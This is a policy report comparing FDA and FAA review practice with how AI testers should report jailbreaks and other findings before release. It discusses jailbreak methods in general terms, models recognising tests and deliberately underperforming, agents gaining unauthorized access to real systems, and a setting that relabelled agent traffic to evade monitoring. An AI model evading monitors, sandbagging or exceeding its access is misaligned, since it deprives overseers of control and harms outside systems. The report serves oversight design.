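If the FDA decides against approval, it sends a complete response letter. The letter must describe all the specific deficiencies the agency has identified and, when possible, recommend what the company could do about them. If an application's data are plainly inadequate, the FDA can reject it before inspecting factories or reviewing the proposed label, so the letter may not cover everything a full review would have found.

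The company can then fix the problems and apply again, withdraw, or ask for a hearing on whether the FDA has grounds to refuse. A new application that answers the letter starts another review of two or six months, depending on how much the FDA has to examine. If the company does nothing for a year, the FDA may treat the application as withdrawn after giving the company 30 days to explain itself.

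The FDA also meets its deadline by sending a complete response letter, so reviewers who still have unanswered questions on the goal date can send one. According to the FDA's preliminary figures, it approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones from fiscal year 2024 in the first round of review. A first refusal is therefore fairly common, and many companies later win approval.

### How a company appeals

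Under FDA regulations, a company that thinks the agency has misread its data or asked for an unnecessary trial should first raise the matter with the reviewers responsible and then, if necessary, meet the heads of the division, the office above it and the center above that. An ombudsman handles complaints about procedure, such as an unanswered letter. If these discussions don't settle a scientific disagreement, the company can use formal dispute resolution, which the FDA's *Formal Dispute Resolution* (2017) describes in detail.

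A company can appeal an FDA regulatory action, such as a clinical hold or a complete response letter. The company can't appeal advice in meeting minutes, because it is free to ignore that advice. Before appealing, it has to ask the official who made the decision to reconsider. It can't argue the same point in another FDA proceeding at the same time. When the FDA accepts an appeal, it sends the company a letter naming the official who will decide and the date an answer is due.

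The deciding official works one management level above the person whose decision the company disputes and has 30 days to respond. The response may be a decision, a request for clarification, a meeting or a plan to consult outside experts. If it isn't a decision, another 30 days begin when the information arrives or the meeting ends. An official who denies the appeal should give reasons and may suggest what would change the outcome. The company can then appeal to the next level and finally ask the FDA's commissioner to review the case, though the commissioner may decline.

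A company appealing an FDA decision cannot introduce new evidence. The FDA counts a new analysis of old data as new evidence, because the first official might have decided differently after seeing it, so the company has to send it back to the original reviewers. This rule keeps the appeal from becoming a second review and makes it fair to judge the first decision on the information available at the time. The rule would work less well for disputes over AI models, because two teams that disagree about a model's capabilities often need to run another test, which would send the dispute back to the original reviewers.

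Formal appeals are rare. The FDA gave 16 responses to appeals for fiscal year 2024, 15 of them within 30 days, and one appeal can receive more than one response. By comparison, companies filed hundreds of replies to clinical holds. Perhaps most disagreements end in the earlier meetings. Companies may also hesitate to challenge an agency that will review their next drug. The published numbers aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

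The FDA gets outside advice from advisory committees, made up mostly of independent doctors and scientists, who discuss the evidence in public and usually vote on the agency's questions. A company can ask for a committee to consider its appeal, but the FDA may refuse if it explains why. The committee's advice doesn't bind the agency. In November 2020, ten members of one committee voted against treating the main supporting trial as primary evidence that Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, worked. One was uncertain and none voted in favour. The FDA approved the drug seven months later, and three members resigned. The public knew that the agency had gone against its advisers and could ask why.

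Arranging a committee also takes time, because the FDA has to find a date, prepare documents and let the members read them. Even without a committee, two successive appeals can take 60 days, twice the longest access period for AI models under the June executive order.

### What companies said about their rejections

For many years the FDA kept most complete response letters secret unless it later approved the drug, so patients and investors learned about rejections mainly from the companies. In 2015, Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. The companies left out 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and efficacy, and when the FDA demanded a new trial, they failed to mention it 40% of the time, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *FDA Publishes 200 Complete Response Letters Increase Transparency Drug Approval*.

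Length partly explains the 85%, since a short press release can't repeat every concern in a long technical letter. It is harder to excuse leaving out a request for a new trial, which can delay a drug by years, or a higher death rate. Lurie and colleagues found seven letters that reported higher death rates among patients who had taken the drug, and only one of the matching press releases mentioned this. The drug study is a good reason to want the tester's version of the 2025 government tests as well as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, though it doesn't prove that the companies left out serious findings.

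In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters and called this "radical transparency". Most of them were already public, and all concerned drugs the FDA had later approved (Wicks and Butler, 2025, *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy*). The bigger change came in September, when the agency released 89 letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. The public had never had access to such letters before (Wicks and Butler, 2025, *Radical Transparency, Act II*).

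The FDA paused its real-time release of letters in April 2026 after a petition from the law firm Covington & Burling, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. In June, the lawyer Eva Temkin argued that publishing letters for unapproved drugs violated the FDA's own regulations and the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that governs how federal agencies act. RAPS's *Expert*, a report from a society of regulatory professionals, also covered the concern that publication could hinder discussion between the agency and companies. AI developers could raise the same objection with more force, because they can respond to unwelcome publicity by refusing the next test.

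The FDA has sent mixed signals since then. On 2 October it set out plans for further openness in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (FDA, 2026). Hobbs (2026) writes in *Watchdog Wednesday* that these plans, together with a new agreement between the FDA and securities regulators, mean officials can check a company's description of an FDA meeting against the agency's own record. That could deter misleading statements even when the record stays private. But on 12 November Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency seemed to have stopped publishing letters. By 2 December Hobbs was drawing lessons from letters that two companies, Summit and Capricor, had received in November. It is unclear whether the FDA has returned to prompt publication as a general policy.

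### Stopping the clock: devices and mergers

When a company sends new information near the end of a drug review, the FDA can extend its goal date by three months if the information is a major amendment, such as the report of a large new safety study. It can do this only once in each round of review, and is supposed to do so only when the new material could lead to approval in that round. For the heart drug, the goal date would move from 2 February to 2 May 2028.

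The review schedule for medical devices is more flexible. Many devices reach the US market after the FDA agrees that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The agency aims to decide within 90 days, but the count pauses while it waits for information it has requested from the company. If it makes a request on day 50, the count resumes from there once the company answers. The company has up to 180 days to do so. A slow answer therefore delays the decision but doesn't reduce the FDA's time for review.

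Merger review combines this kind of pause with permission by default. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then usually wait 30 days. If neither agency acts, the companies may merge. If the investigating agency needs more information, it can issue a second request, a demand for documents and data that often takes months to satisfy. The companies must then ordinarily wait until 30 days after they comply. For example, companies that notify the agencies on 1 March could ordinarily merge after 31 March, but if they receive a second request on 30 March and finish complying on 30 June, they have to wait until 30 July.

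The agency can't block a merger on its own. When that period ends, the companies may go ahead unless the agency asks a court to stop them. The government can still challenge the merger later. Companies sometimes withdraw their notice and file it again to give the agency another 30 days, hoping to avoid a second request. After a second request, they often agree with the agency not to merge for a certain time, even if the legal period runs out.

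A pause like this stops a company from winning by delay, but it also lets the government hold up a deal without showing that the deal is harmful. The agency decides how much to demand, and producing the documents can cost millions of dollars, so some companies abandon the merger instead. If AI testers could pause the deadline whenever they wanted more information, developers would reasonably ask for a limit like the FDA's single extension.

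### Written disagreements and the Boeing 737 MAX

For medical devices, US law requires the FDA to document significant differences of opinion behind its major decisions and how it resolved them. Aircraft regulators keep a similar record for individual technical questions. A manufacturer needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a new design. When a significant question comes up during certification, such as how an old rule applies to a new kind of engine, FAA staff open an issue paper with the question and the agency's position. The manufacturer adds its position and the FAA records the conclusion, so engineers who join the project years later can see what each side argued.

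The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX with a fatal flaw. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. These employees had technical knowledge that the agency lacked, but Boeing paid their salaries and managed their careers.

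The House Transportation Committee found in its final report of September 2020 that some of these employees knew about a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. The employees did not report the test to the FAA.

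Boeing had also changed MCAS during development so that it could operate at low speeds. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about this change. The group left MCAS out of its report, so airline pilots' manuals and training did not cover it. Those officials could not have used an issue paper to settle a disagreement over the low-speed version because they didn't know it existed.

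In another case, the FAA did know about the problem. Some of its specialists argued that debris from a broken engine could cut the MAX's rudder cables. Boeing disagreed, and FAA managers accepted the company's position, according to the House committee. The cables played no part in the crashes. The specialists' recorded objection made no difference because the managers who made the decision were also under pressure to finish the project.

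Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and gives the agency more control over which company employees may act on its behalf. AI testers likewise know only about the versions that developers give them, so if testers must report their findings, developers must also be required to report changes to their models.

### Do deadlines make reviews worse?

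Deadlines clearly affect when the FDA approves drugs. The agency aims to review standard applications without a new active ingredient within ten months. Its 2025 performance report lists 27 such applications received in fiscal year 2024 and approved within 10.1 months. Of these, 21 took between 9.9 and 10.1 months. People often finish work just before it is due, so this pattern alone doesn't show that reviewers were less thorough.

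*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2008) compared the safety of drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a review deadline with that of drugs it approved at other times. The odds that a drug would later leave the market for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high in the deadline group. The odds of a later black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high. Few drugs had either outcome, so the estimates were very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

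FDA officials disputed the results in a letter to the journal, saying that the data contained errors and that after corrections the link with safety withdrawals was no longer statistically significant. In 2012, Carpenter and three other political scientists again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards. Their paper, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, also included data on advisory committees, which suggested that deadlines might cut short the discussion late in a review.

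Deadlines may not fully explain the difference, because difficult applications take longer and drugs with unclear risks could end up near the deadline however carefully the staff worked. But the comparison group also included drugs approved after their deadlines, so difficulty is less likely to explain all of it. In 2005, Ernst Berndt and colleagues found no significant rise in the share of drugs withdrawn for safety reasons after the 1992 law introduced fees and deadlines. Withdrawals are so rare, however, that a study of this kind could easily miss a moderate increase.

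Unwritten deadlines provide more evidence. Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li reported in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021) that drug approvals in several countries rise in December, at the end of each month and before major holidays. Drugs approved at those times had more reports of serious side effects, including deaths. How difficult a drug is to review has little obvious connection with the calendar, so this pattern is harder to explain by differences between the drugs. The researchers' explanation is that regulators rush to finish pending reviews before these dates.

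Together, these studies make it fairly likely that deadlines sometimes lower the quality of review, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The older studies predate changes that began in 2012, when the FDA gave itself the extra 60 days before the clock starts for drugs with new active ingredients and added the mid-cycle and late-cycle discussions. For the next fee agreement, the agency has proposed an outside assessment of its first-round reviews, according to RAPS's *PDUFA VIII*. Its aims include fewer missed deadlines, extensions and complete response letters. A drop in those letters would be good if it came from better applications, but not if reviewers had become reluctant to refuse approval.

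The evidence applies most directly to deadlines for judging whether a whole product is safe. An AI tester that has to report a jailbreak within two days only has to describe what happened and how sure it is, not judge whether the model is safe. A short reporting deadline should therefore do less damage than an equally short deadline for clearing a model, provided the tester can correct its first report later.

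### What AI testing could borrow

Giving written reasons is the easiest of these practices for AI testers to copy. A tester could telephone the developer about a serious finding, then send a document describing the evidence and what would resolve the concern, much as the FDA does for a clinical hold. The FDA allows itself 30 days to send the written explanation, which would be far too long before a launch, but AI testers could set a shorter deadline.

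A testing agreement could also copy the change of default, so that the release would go ahead on the planned date unless the tester reported a serious finding in writing. After such a report, the release would wait for an answer and a retest. The developer could rely on the planned date if the tester had nothing to report, and the tester would not have to certify that the model was safe. As with major amendments to drug applications, the agreement could extend the test window once if the developer replaced the model with a substantially different version partway through. It could also name the official who hears an objection and the date the answer is due, which would cost nothing and would not require either side to reveal secrets.

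The FDA's legal authority is much harder to reproduce. A company that sells an unapproved drug breaks the law, so it has to take a complete response letter seriously even if it thinks the reviewers are wrong. A hold under a voluntary testing agreement would work only if the developer had agreed to it beforehand and kept its word. Some bills in Congress would change this.

The FDA and drug companies also have a more settled idea of what counts as evidence. The agency looks for well-controlled trials, and a company can ask it to assess the design of a major trial before the trial starts. The FDA is supposed to answer within 45 days and explain any objection. In fiscal year 2024 it met the deadline for 102 of 107 requests. If both sides have agreed that a trial should measure deaths over two years, they have less to argue about when the results arrive. AI testers and developers could likewise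 agree in advance on some tasks, the number of attempts and the score that would raise concern. They couldn't settle everything this way, because testers want to keep some methods secret and a new model may have abilities that nobody thought to test.

Time and staff are the tightest constraints. The FDA's median time to approve a standard application was 12 months in fiscal year 2025, and AI developers often replace a model sooner than that. Reviewing one application for a new drug or biological product takes an average of 7,849 staff hours. Doing that much work on a single AI model in a 30-day test window would take about 45 full-time staff. The drug review program cost $1.76 billion that year, and company fees covered about 77% of it. CAISI's yearly budget of $10 million would fund that program for roughly two days.

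## What should testers have to report, to whom and how soon?

An AI tester with a 30-day test window can't wait as long as a drug reviewer to report a serious finding, but a report written in an hour will leave out things the developer needs. The tester would solve most of this problem by sending a short notice as soon as it had a serious result and a full report a few days later, once its staff had checked their work.

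### What goes into a report

Testers should report the stage-play jailbreak described earlier with a specific result, such as "The release version answered 14 of 20 virus-culture questions in play form." The developer can check or dispute that claim, and run the same 20 questions again after the repair. This is much better than reporting that "the biological safeguards are weak," because the developer can't tell from that what to repair or when it has finished.

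To reproduce a jailbreak, a developer needs the exact prompts, the model's settings, any software tools used, the number of attempts, and the rule for deciding that an answer was harmful. Without these details, engineers have to rediscover the jailbreak themselves, and a sceptical developer has a fair reason to do nothing. In June 2026 Anthropic objected that it had only "verbal evidence" of the jailbreak behind the government's order, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Working prompts are dangerous, so the tester should send them over a secure channel to a few named people.

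The report also has to identify the model version and its active safeguards, because virus instructions from a "helpful only" version, which isn't trained to refuse, don't show that any safeguard failed. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, discloses which version it used for each evaluation. These details also protect the tester if the developer changes a filter on day 10 and then can't reproduce a jailbreak from day 4, since the jailbreak may have worked before the change.

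Testers can easily leave out elicitation effort, the work they put into getting a model to perform at its best, and a score means little without it. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the government testing institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises testers who adjust their methods as they go to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A developer could then see whether a high score came from the model's general ability or from repeated tuning on the same tasks.

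Reporting effort matters even more when the tester finds nothing. In January 2026, according to CNAS, people attacking Anthropic's defences made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. A month later the British institute developed a stronger method. It starts with harmful prompts so distorted by random noise that some get through, then gradually removes the noise while improving the attack text. By June the institute needed only hours to develop a jailbreak for single-turn conversations with Claude Fable 5, and days to extend it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Different safeguards may explain part of the contrast, but a null result applies only to the methods and hours the testers used.

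If 300 independent jailbreak attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, because the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who automates 1,000 attempts would expect about ten successes. If a report says "no jailbreak found" without giving the number of attempts, readers can't tell how much testing was done.

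Testers should also report null results. If release goes ahead unless the tester objects, the developer needs to know whether a silent tester found nothing or never looked. For the same reason, the report should list any planned tests that weren't run, and why. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a good example from outside government. That summer, METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated an incident in which OpenAI's internal models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A reader who didn't know this would trust their conclusions too much.

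Testers should report the uncertainty in every score. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. If the developer and the tester had agreed beforehand that 85% would raise concern, a score of 83% reported alone would look like a pass. The interval extends past 85%, so both sides can see that the result is inconclusive and that they need more tasks. If another AI system graded the answers, testers should also report the share of answers that people checked and how often they disagreed with the grader.

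A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave more carefully than it would with customers or, in a test of dangerous capabilities, deliberately do badly. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Testers can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, then report how often these appeared and whether the model behaved differently in those runs. Finding no such remarks is only weak reassurance, since a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

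Finally, testers should report their own accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security evaluations built by an outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The British institute has publicly reported an incident that occurred during its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. After such an accident, the tester has to tell both the developer and the owner of the affected system, and the owner usually needs to know more urgently.

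Testers have no standard reporting form yet. CAISI has produced a template for evaluation reports, but the AI Security Institute lists as open questions how flexible such templates should be and what testers should share. A fixed form suits the first notice best, because that notice needs only the finding, the steps to reproduce it and the model version.

### Rating severity

A severity scale can help a developer decide which reports to deal with first. In July 2026, after the government let Claude Fable 5 back online, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it had worked on with its Project Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

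The level comes from four scores:

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Widely available tools can do the same | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many distinct attack tasks the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets and kinds of attack |
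| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt that works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret that a trusted reporter keeps | Already public, or almost as easy to find |

Adding the scores gives a provisional level, but if capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Assessors can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak exposes a critical flaw in widely used software, if no repair is likely soon, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous in combination with another open finding. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from the two ends of the scale. A public prompt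 that turns off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and an SQL injection example (a basic attack on databases) from common tutorials is CJS-0.

Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows that a jailbreak's severity rating depends on what other tools attackers have. Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool that a vast number of programs use, became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, it would have received a severe rating because it would have given an attacker a way into systems all over the world. A jailbreak that leads a model to find the same flaw today is rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects it.

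This makes sense as a measure of added risk, but it also lets developers routinely answer findings by showing that a rival's model does the same. Anthropic argued along those lines in June. If each company measures itself against the others, all of their models could become more dangerous while every jailbreak still gets a modest rating. A tester could guard against this by also reporting the absolute result, for example that the model wrote a working attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

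The draft's discoverability score causes a particular problem before release because it is zero for any technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Government testers are trusted reporters, so a jailbreak they found in an afternoon could score the same as one that took months. A zero is fair on the day of the report, when hardly anyone knows the technique, but it is a poor guide to the month after launch, when thousands of people will be looking for it. Testers should instead estimate how long a competent attacker with public access would need to find the technique, based on how long their own staff took.

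Adding the scores can also hide an extreme result. A jailbreak with the maximum capability gain of 4 could have a total of only 4 if it works on one target, takes great skill and remains secret. The rule that assessors may raise a level is meant for such cases, but the draft doesn't specify who the assessors are. If the developer assesses its own model, the rule offers little protection.

*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the cybersecurity newsletter Resilient Cyber, predicts that the jailbreak scale will have the same problem as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS gave the industry a common language. But for years the US government also used it to set repair deadlines, even though a score doesn't show whether anyone is attacking the flaw or whether the affected computer matters. CISA eventually replaced that approach with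 one that takes more account of circumstances. On the jailbreak scale, a jailbreak of a customer service chatbot would get the same rating as the same jailbreak of an agent with access to a company's live systems, though the second could do far more damage.

It also objects that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will lack credibility, and proposes moving the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that sets software security standards. The writer acknowledges having helped to found OWASP's competing scoring project, but the objection is still sound. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, proposed a jailbreak rating system modelled on CVSS. A shared industry scale would spare testers from translating between companies' scales, but the companies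 would still own it.

### Findings that aren't jailbreaks

The CJS scale covers only cyber jailbreaks, but two of its criteria transfer reasonably well to a dangerous capability: how much a model's hacking skill adds to existing tools, and how many kinds of target it works on. Discoverability loses most of its meaning, because every customer has access to the capability unless safeguards block it. The scale also does not account for the most important factor here, how long the people who run the vulnerable systems need to protect them.

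The scale does not work at all for loss of control, where a model acts against its developer's wishes. During a three-week pilot inside Anthropic, METR noticed that the company's monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, its coding tool. Charnock and colleagues recount that changing one setting relabelled an AI agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring entirely. This gives an outside attacker no new hacking ability, so the finding would score zero for capability gain and be rated "informational", even though the flaw would be very useful to an agent trying to avoid supervision.

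A scale for such findings would have to consider other facts: how often the model misbehaved without prompting, whether it tried to hide what it did, what it had access to, and whether the developer's monitoring would have caught it. Combining these findings with jailbreaks in a single score would make the score harder to interpret. The different scales could still lead to the same responses. For instance, a "high" finding of any kind could entitle the tester to a retest before release.

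The deadline for the first notice shouldn't depend on a severity score, because scoring takes time and the two sides will often disagree about the score. A simpler rule is for the tester to send the notice whenever a test result, if correct, would be a reason to delay release or change the safeguards.

### Who should receive a finding

Testers should report to the developer first, and the agreement should name a person there to receive the findings. Charnock and colleagues recommend making a senior employee formally accountable for reviewing findings, with serious or unresolved ones going to the board or another oversight body. Their recommendation is for embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Under their scheme, the government learns of a finding only after other routes have failed. When the tester is part of the government,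 the government may know before the developer does, so the agreement has to specify who else in government can receive the finding.

Other agencies can use a finding to protect hospitals and other exposed systems. But each agency that receives it adds to the risk of a leak, and a developer that expects a regulator to use the finding against it will offer less access next time. A reasonable compromise is for testers to promptly share what an agency needs to defend its systems, such as the kind of attack and the software at risk, without sharing working jailbreaks. Testers should tell the developer no later than they tell other agencies.

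Allied testers have citizens of their own who will use the model, and where the developer's agreement allows sharing, they can repeat a test and catch mistakes. But their security may be weaker, and some may be unable to check the results they receive. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the roles of all ten members of the international network of institutes in the network's three published joint tests. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya wrote tasks and translated test data for one test, but the paper found no record that it had run a model. An ally in that position has to take the result on trust, so it needs a statement of the uncertainty and a list of missing tests even more than the developer does.

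It is harder to decide whether to warn rival developers whose models have the same weakness. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), a proposal from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, objects that researchers often tell only one developer about a flaw and ignore the other companies it affects. However, a direct warning could expose an unannounced model or give rivals something to use against a competitor. A government tester can avoid this by trying the technique on the other companies' public models and reporting each success to the company concerned, as a finding about its own product. The reports don't have to reveal where the technique first worked. Most researchers lack the staff to do this. The tester also learns what attackers can already do with other models, which it needs to know to rate capability gain.

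The public has an interest in knowing whether a product is safe, and researchers can correct a tester's mistakes only if they can read its work, but the public doesn't need a working jailbreak. The Canadian guide deals with this by matching the detail to the audience. Developers get the full vulnerability, trusted governments get sensitive information under controls, and the public gets enough to understand the result without being able to repeat the attack. For a government tester, this could mean the following:

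| Recipient | When | What |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Immediately | Everything needed to reproduce the finding |
| Agencies that protect affected systems | Same day as the developer | Kind of attack and systems at risk |
| Allied testers | After the full report, where the agreement allows | Results, uncertainty and missing tests; prompts only if they will retest |
| Rival developers | As soon as the tester reproduces it on their model | The finding as it affects their own model |
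| Public | At release or soon after | Scope, general results, missing tests, and whether serious findings remain open |

### A standing process and a standard for outside testers

CNAS's proposal, published while Fable 5 was still offline, recommends that CAISI and the NSA jointly run a permanent process for handling jailbreaks. Staff would receive reports, reproduce the attack and its variants, try it on models from across the industry, and rate its severity. They would also coordinate what other agencies learn and authorize public disclosure. They would meet monthly with developers to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead. The government's response would depend on the severity rating and could range from requesting a patch to cutting off public access.

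The proposal has four criteria of its own: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Unlocks and diffusion roughly match capability gain and discoverability in Anthropic's scale. Depth, which is new, separates a jailbreak that works for a single question from one that keeps working through a long conversation, or through a long task in which the model acts as an agent. This would partly answer Resilient Cyber's complaint about missing context, because a jailbreak that keeps working through a long task can do more harm.

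Reproducing every jailbreak before responding would have been valuable in June, when officials and Anthropic disagreed about what the evidence showed. But the proposal sets no deadline for telling the developer, and a process that reproduces, compares and rates an attack before informing anyone could use up much of a test window. The developer should get the first notice when the report comes in, before the rating. Giving the NSA half the job would also bring its intelligence interests into decisions about disclosure.

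Testers outside government have already written some rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of independent evaluators, has a standard called AEF-1. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, a credible evaluation needs enough access to the model, enough computing power to explore, enough time, and control over the methods and the presentation of results. Enough access means at least the freedom to put any question to the model, and ideally a view of its internal workings.

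SecureBio, a member of the forum, explains how it applies the standard. It accepts no funding that depends on the results, and it states publicly when its access was inadequate. Developers see its reports before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio withholds something, it says whether the gap affects its conclusions. That last practice takes almost no effort and would suit governments well. Readers of the 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet knew that the British institute had withheld its biology results but couldn't tell whether those results would have changed the overall conclusions.

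A government body would struggle to meet the condition on control over results. CAISI can't promise to present its findings as it sees fit if the White House can stop it from publishing. The standard also deals mainly with the quality and independence of an evaluation, so a tester could meet those conditions while withholding a severe finding for three weeks. Adan and colleagues add that the standard assumes a tester already has access and doesn't address whether it could keep that access after an unwelcome finding. This is a concern for CAISI and the British institute because they test by invitation.

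### How soon

Existing deadlines for reporting AI incidents apply to developers rather than testers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set them by law. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets them for developers who voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

| Rule | Event | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
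| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

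None of these rules requires CAISI, the NSA or the British institute to report anything to a developer. The rules also don't cover most test findings. SB 53, for example, covers injuries and deaths from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to escape supervision, except in a test designed to bring out that deception. A tester that gets virus instructions from an unreleased model has good reason to act, but no incident has happened yet.

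The EU code's deadlines wouldn't work well for testing before release. Fifteen days is half of the longest access period under the June executive order. The code's tiers also depend on the harm that has already occurred, and there should be none in a test before release. The code's sequence of reports is more useful because developers don't have to know everything by the first deadline. They send an initial report, update it at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

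A tester could probably send the first notice within 24 hours and the full report within another two days. The notice would mostly contain material the tester already has, such as the prompts and settings that produced the result. Less serious findings could go into a weekly summary. The main drawback of speed is false alarms, and a developer that gets too many will start to ignore them. It would help if the tester marked the notice as provisional and estimated how likely the finding is to be correct. The tester should also have to withdraw a mistaken notice as quickly as it sent it.

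The agreement has to define when the 24 hours begin. If they begin when staff confirm a result, a cautious team could take a week to confirm it. Starting them when someone first sees the result is better, but still gives testers a reason not to look. Automated tests also produce far more text than people can read, so serious incidents can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's first search for evaluations that had reached the real internet covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It didn't identify a fourth, which dated from January, until August 2026. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Testers could therefore also promise to screen their transcripts within a fixed time, such as two days after each run.

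### A 30-day window, day by day

In the illustrative calendar below, the developer gives the tester access on 1 April and plans to release the model on 1 May. Each repair takes ten days and each retest three, including weekends. The tester sends a first notice within a day of discovery and a full report within three days. Real repairs can take from a day to several months, so how the durations add up matters more than their exact lengths.

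| Date | What happens | Days to planned release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Developer delivers the release version and a version without safeguards | 30 |
| 4 April | Tester finds a universal jailbreak for biological questions | 27 |
| 5 April | First notice with working prompts; repair begins | 26 |
| 7 April | Full report on the biological jailbreak | 24 |
| 15 April | Developer delivers repaired safeguards | 16 |
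| 18 April | Retest ends | 13 |
| 26 April | Tester finds a jailbreak that lets the model carry out a long cyberattack as an agent | 5 |
| 27 April | First notice with working prompts; repair begins | 4 |
| 29 April | Full report on the agent jailbreak | 2 |
| 1 May | Planned release | 0 |
| 7 May | Earliest date for the repair of the agent jailbreak | 6 days late |
| 10 May | Retest of that repair ends | 9 days late |

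After the biological jailbreak is repaired and retested, 13 days remain. If the retest shows that a reworded prompt still gets through, the developer has just enough time for another ten-day repair and three-day retest before 1 May. For the agent jailbreak, the developer has only four days after the notice, but repairing and retesting it takes 13. If the developer built a filter in one day, the tester could finish checking it on 1 May, but there would be no time to correct it if it failed.

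If the agreement required only a final report by 24 April, with no deadline for the first notice, a tester could hold back the biological jailbreak until then and still comply. The developer would then have seven days before launch to do 13 days of work, even though the tester had found the problem in the first week. A deadline for the final report is still useful, because it forces the tester to set out its null results, its uncertainty and the tests it didn't run while the developer can still use them. But the agreement must also require the 24-hour notice.

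The tester discovers the agent jailbreak two days after the final-report date, so under a narrow reading of the agreement, the tester might not have to report it. A late-finding rule would close this gap by keeping the 24-hour notice requirement in force until release and afterwards for as long as the tester has access. It could also require the two sides to meet within two days of a late notice, in this case by 29 April. They could agree to release the model without its agent features, limit it to a small group of customers, or postpone the release. If they can't agree, the default rule applies.

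An extension would give them the missing time. Suppose a severe finding in the last 13 days lets the tester delay the release once, by up to 14 days, to 15 May. The repair and retest of the agent jailbreak would end on 10 May, with five days left, but a failed retest would need another 13 days and run until 23 May, past the new date. The agreement could limit the extension to the late finding and anything the repair might have broken, so that it doesn't become a second test window. OpenAI has already agreed to extend an outside assessment. It allowed METR and Redwood Research two extra visits to clear up questions from earlier drafts, and an investigation planned for two days took six.

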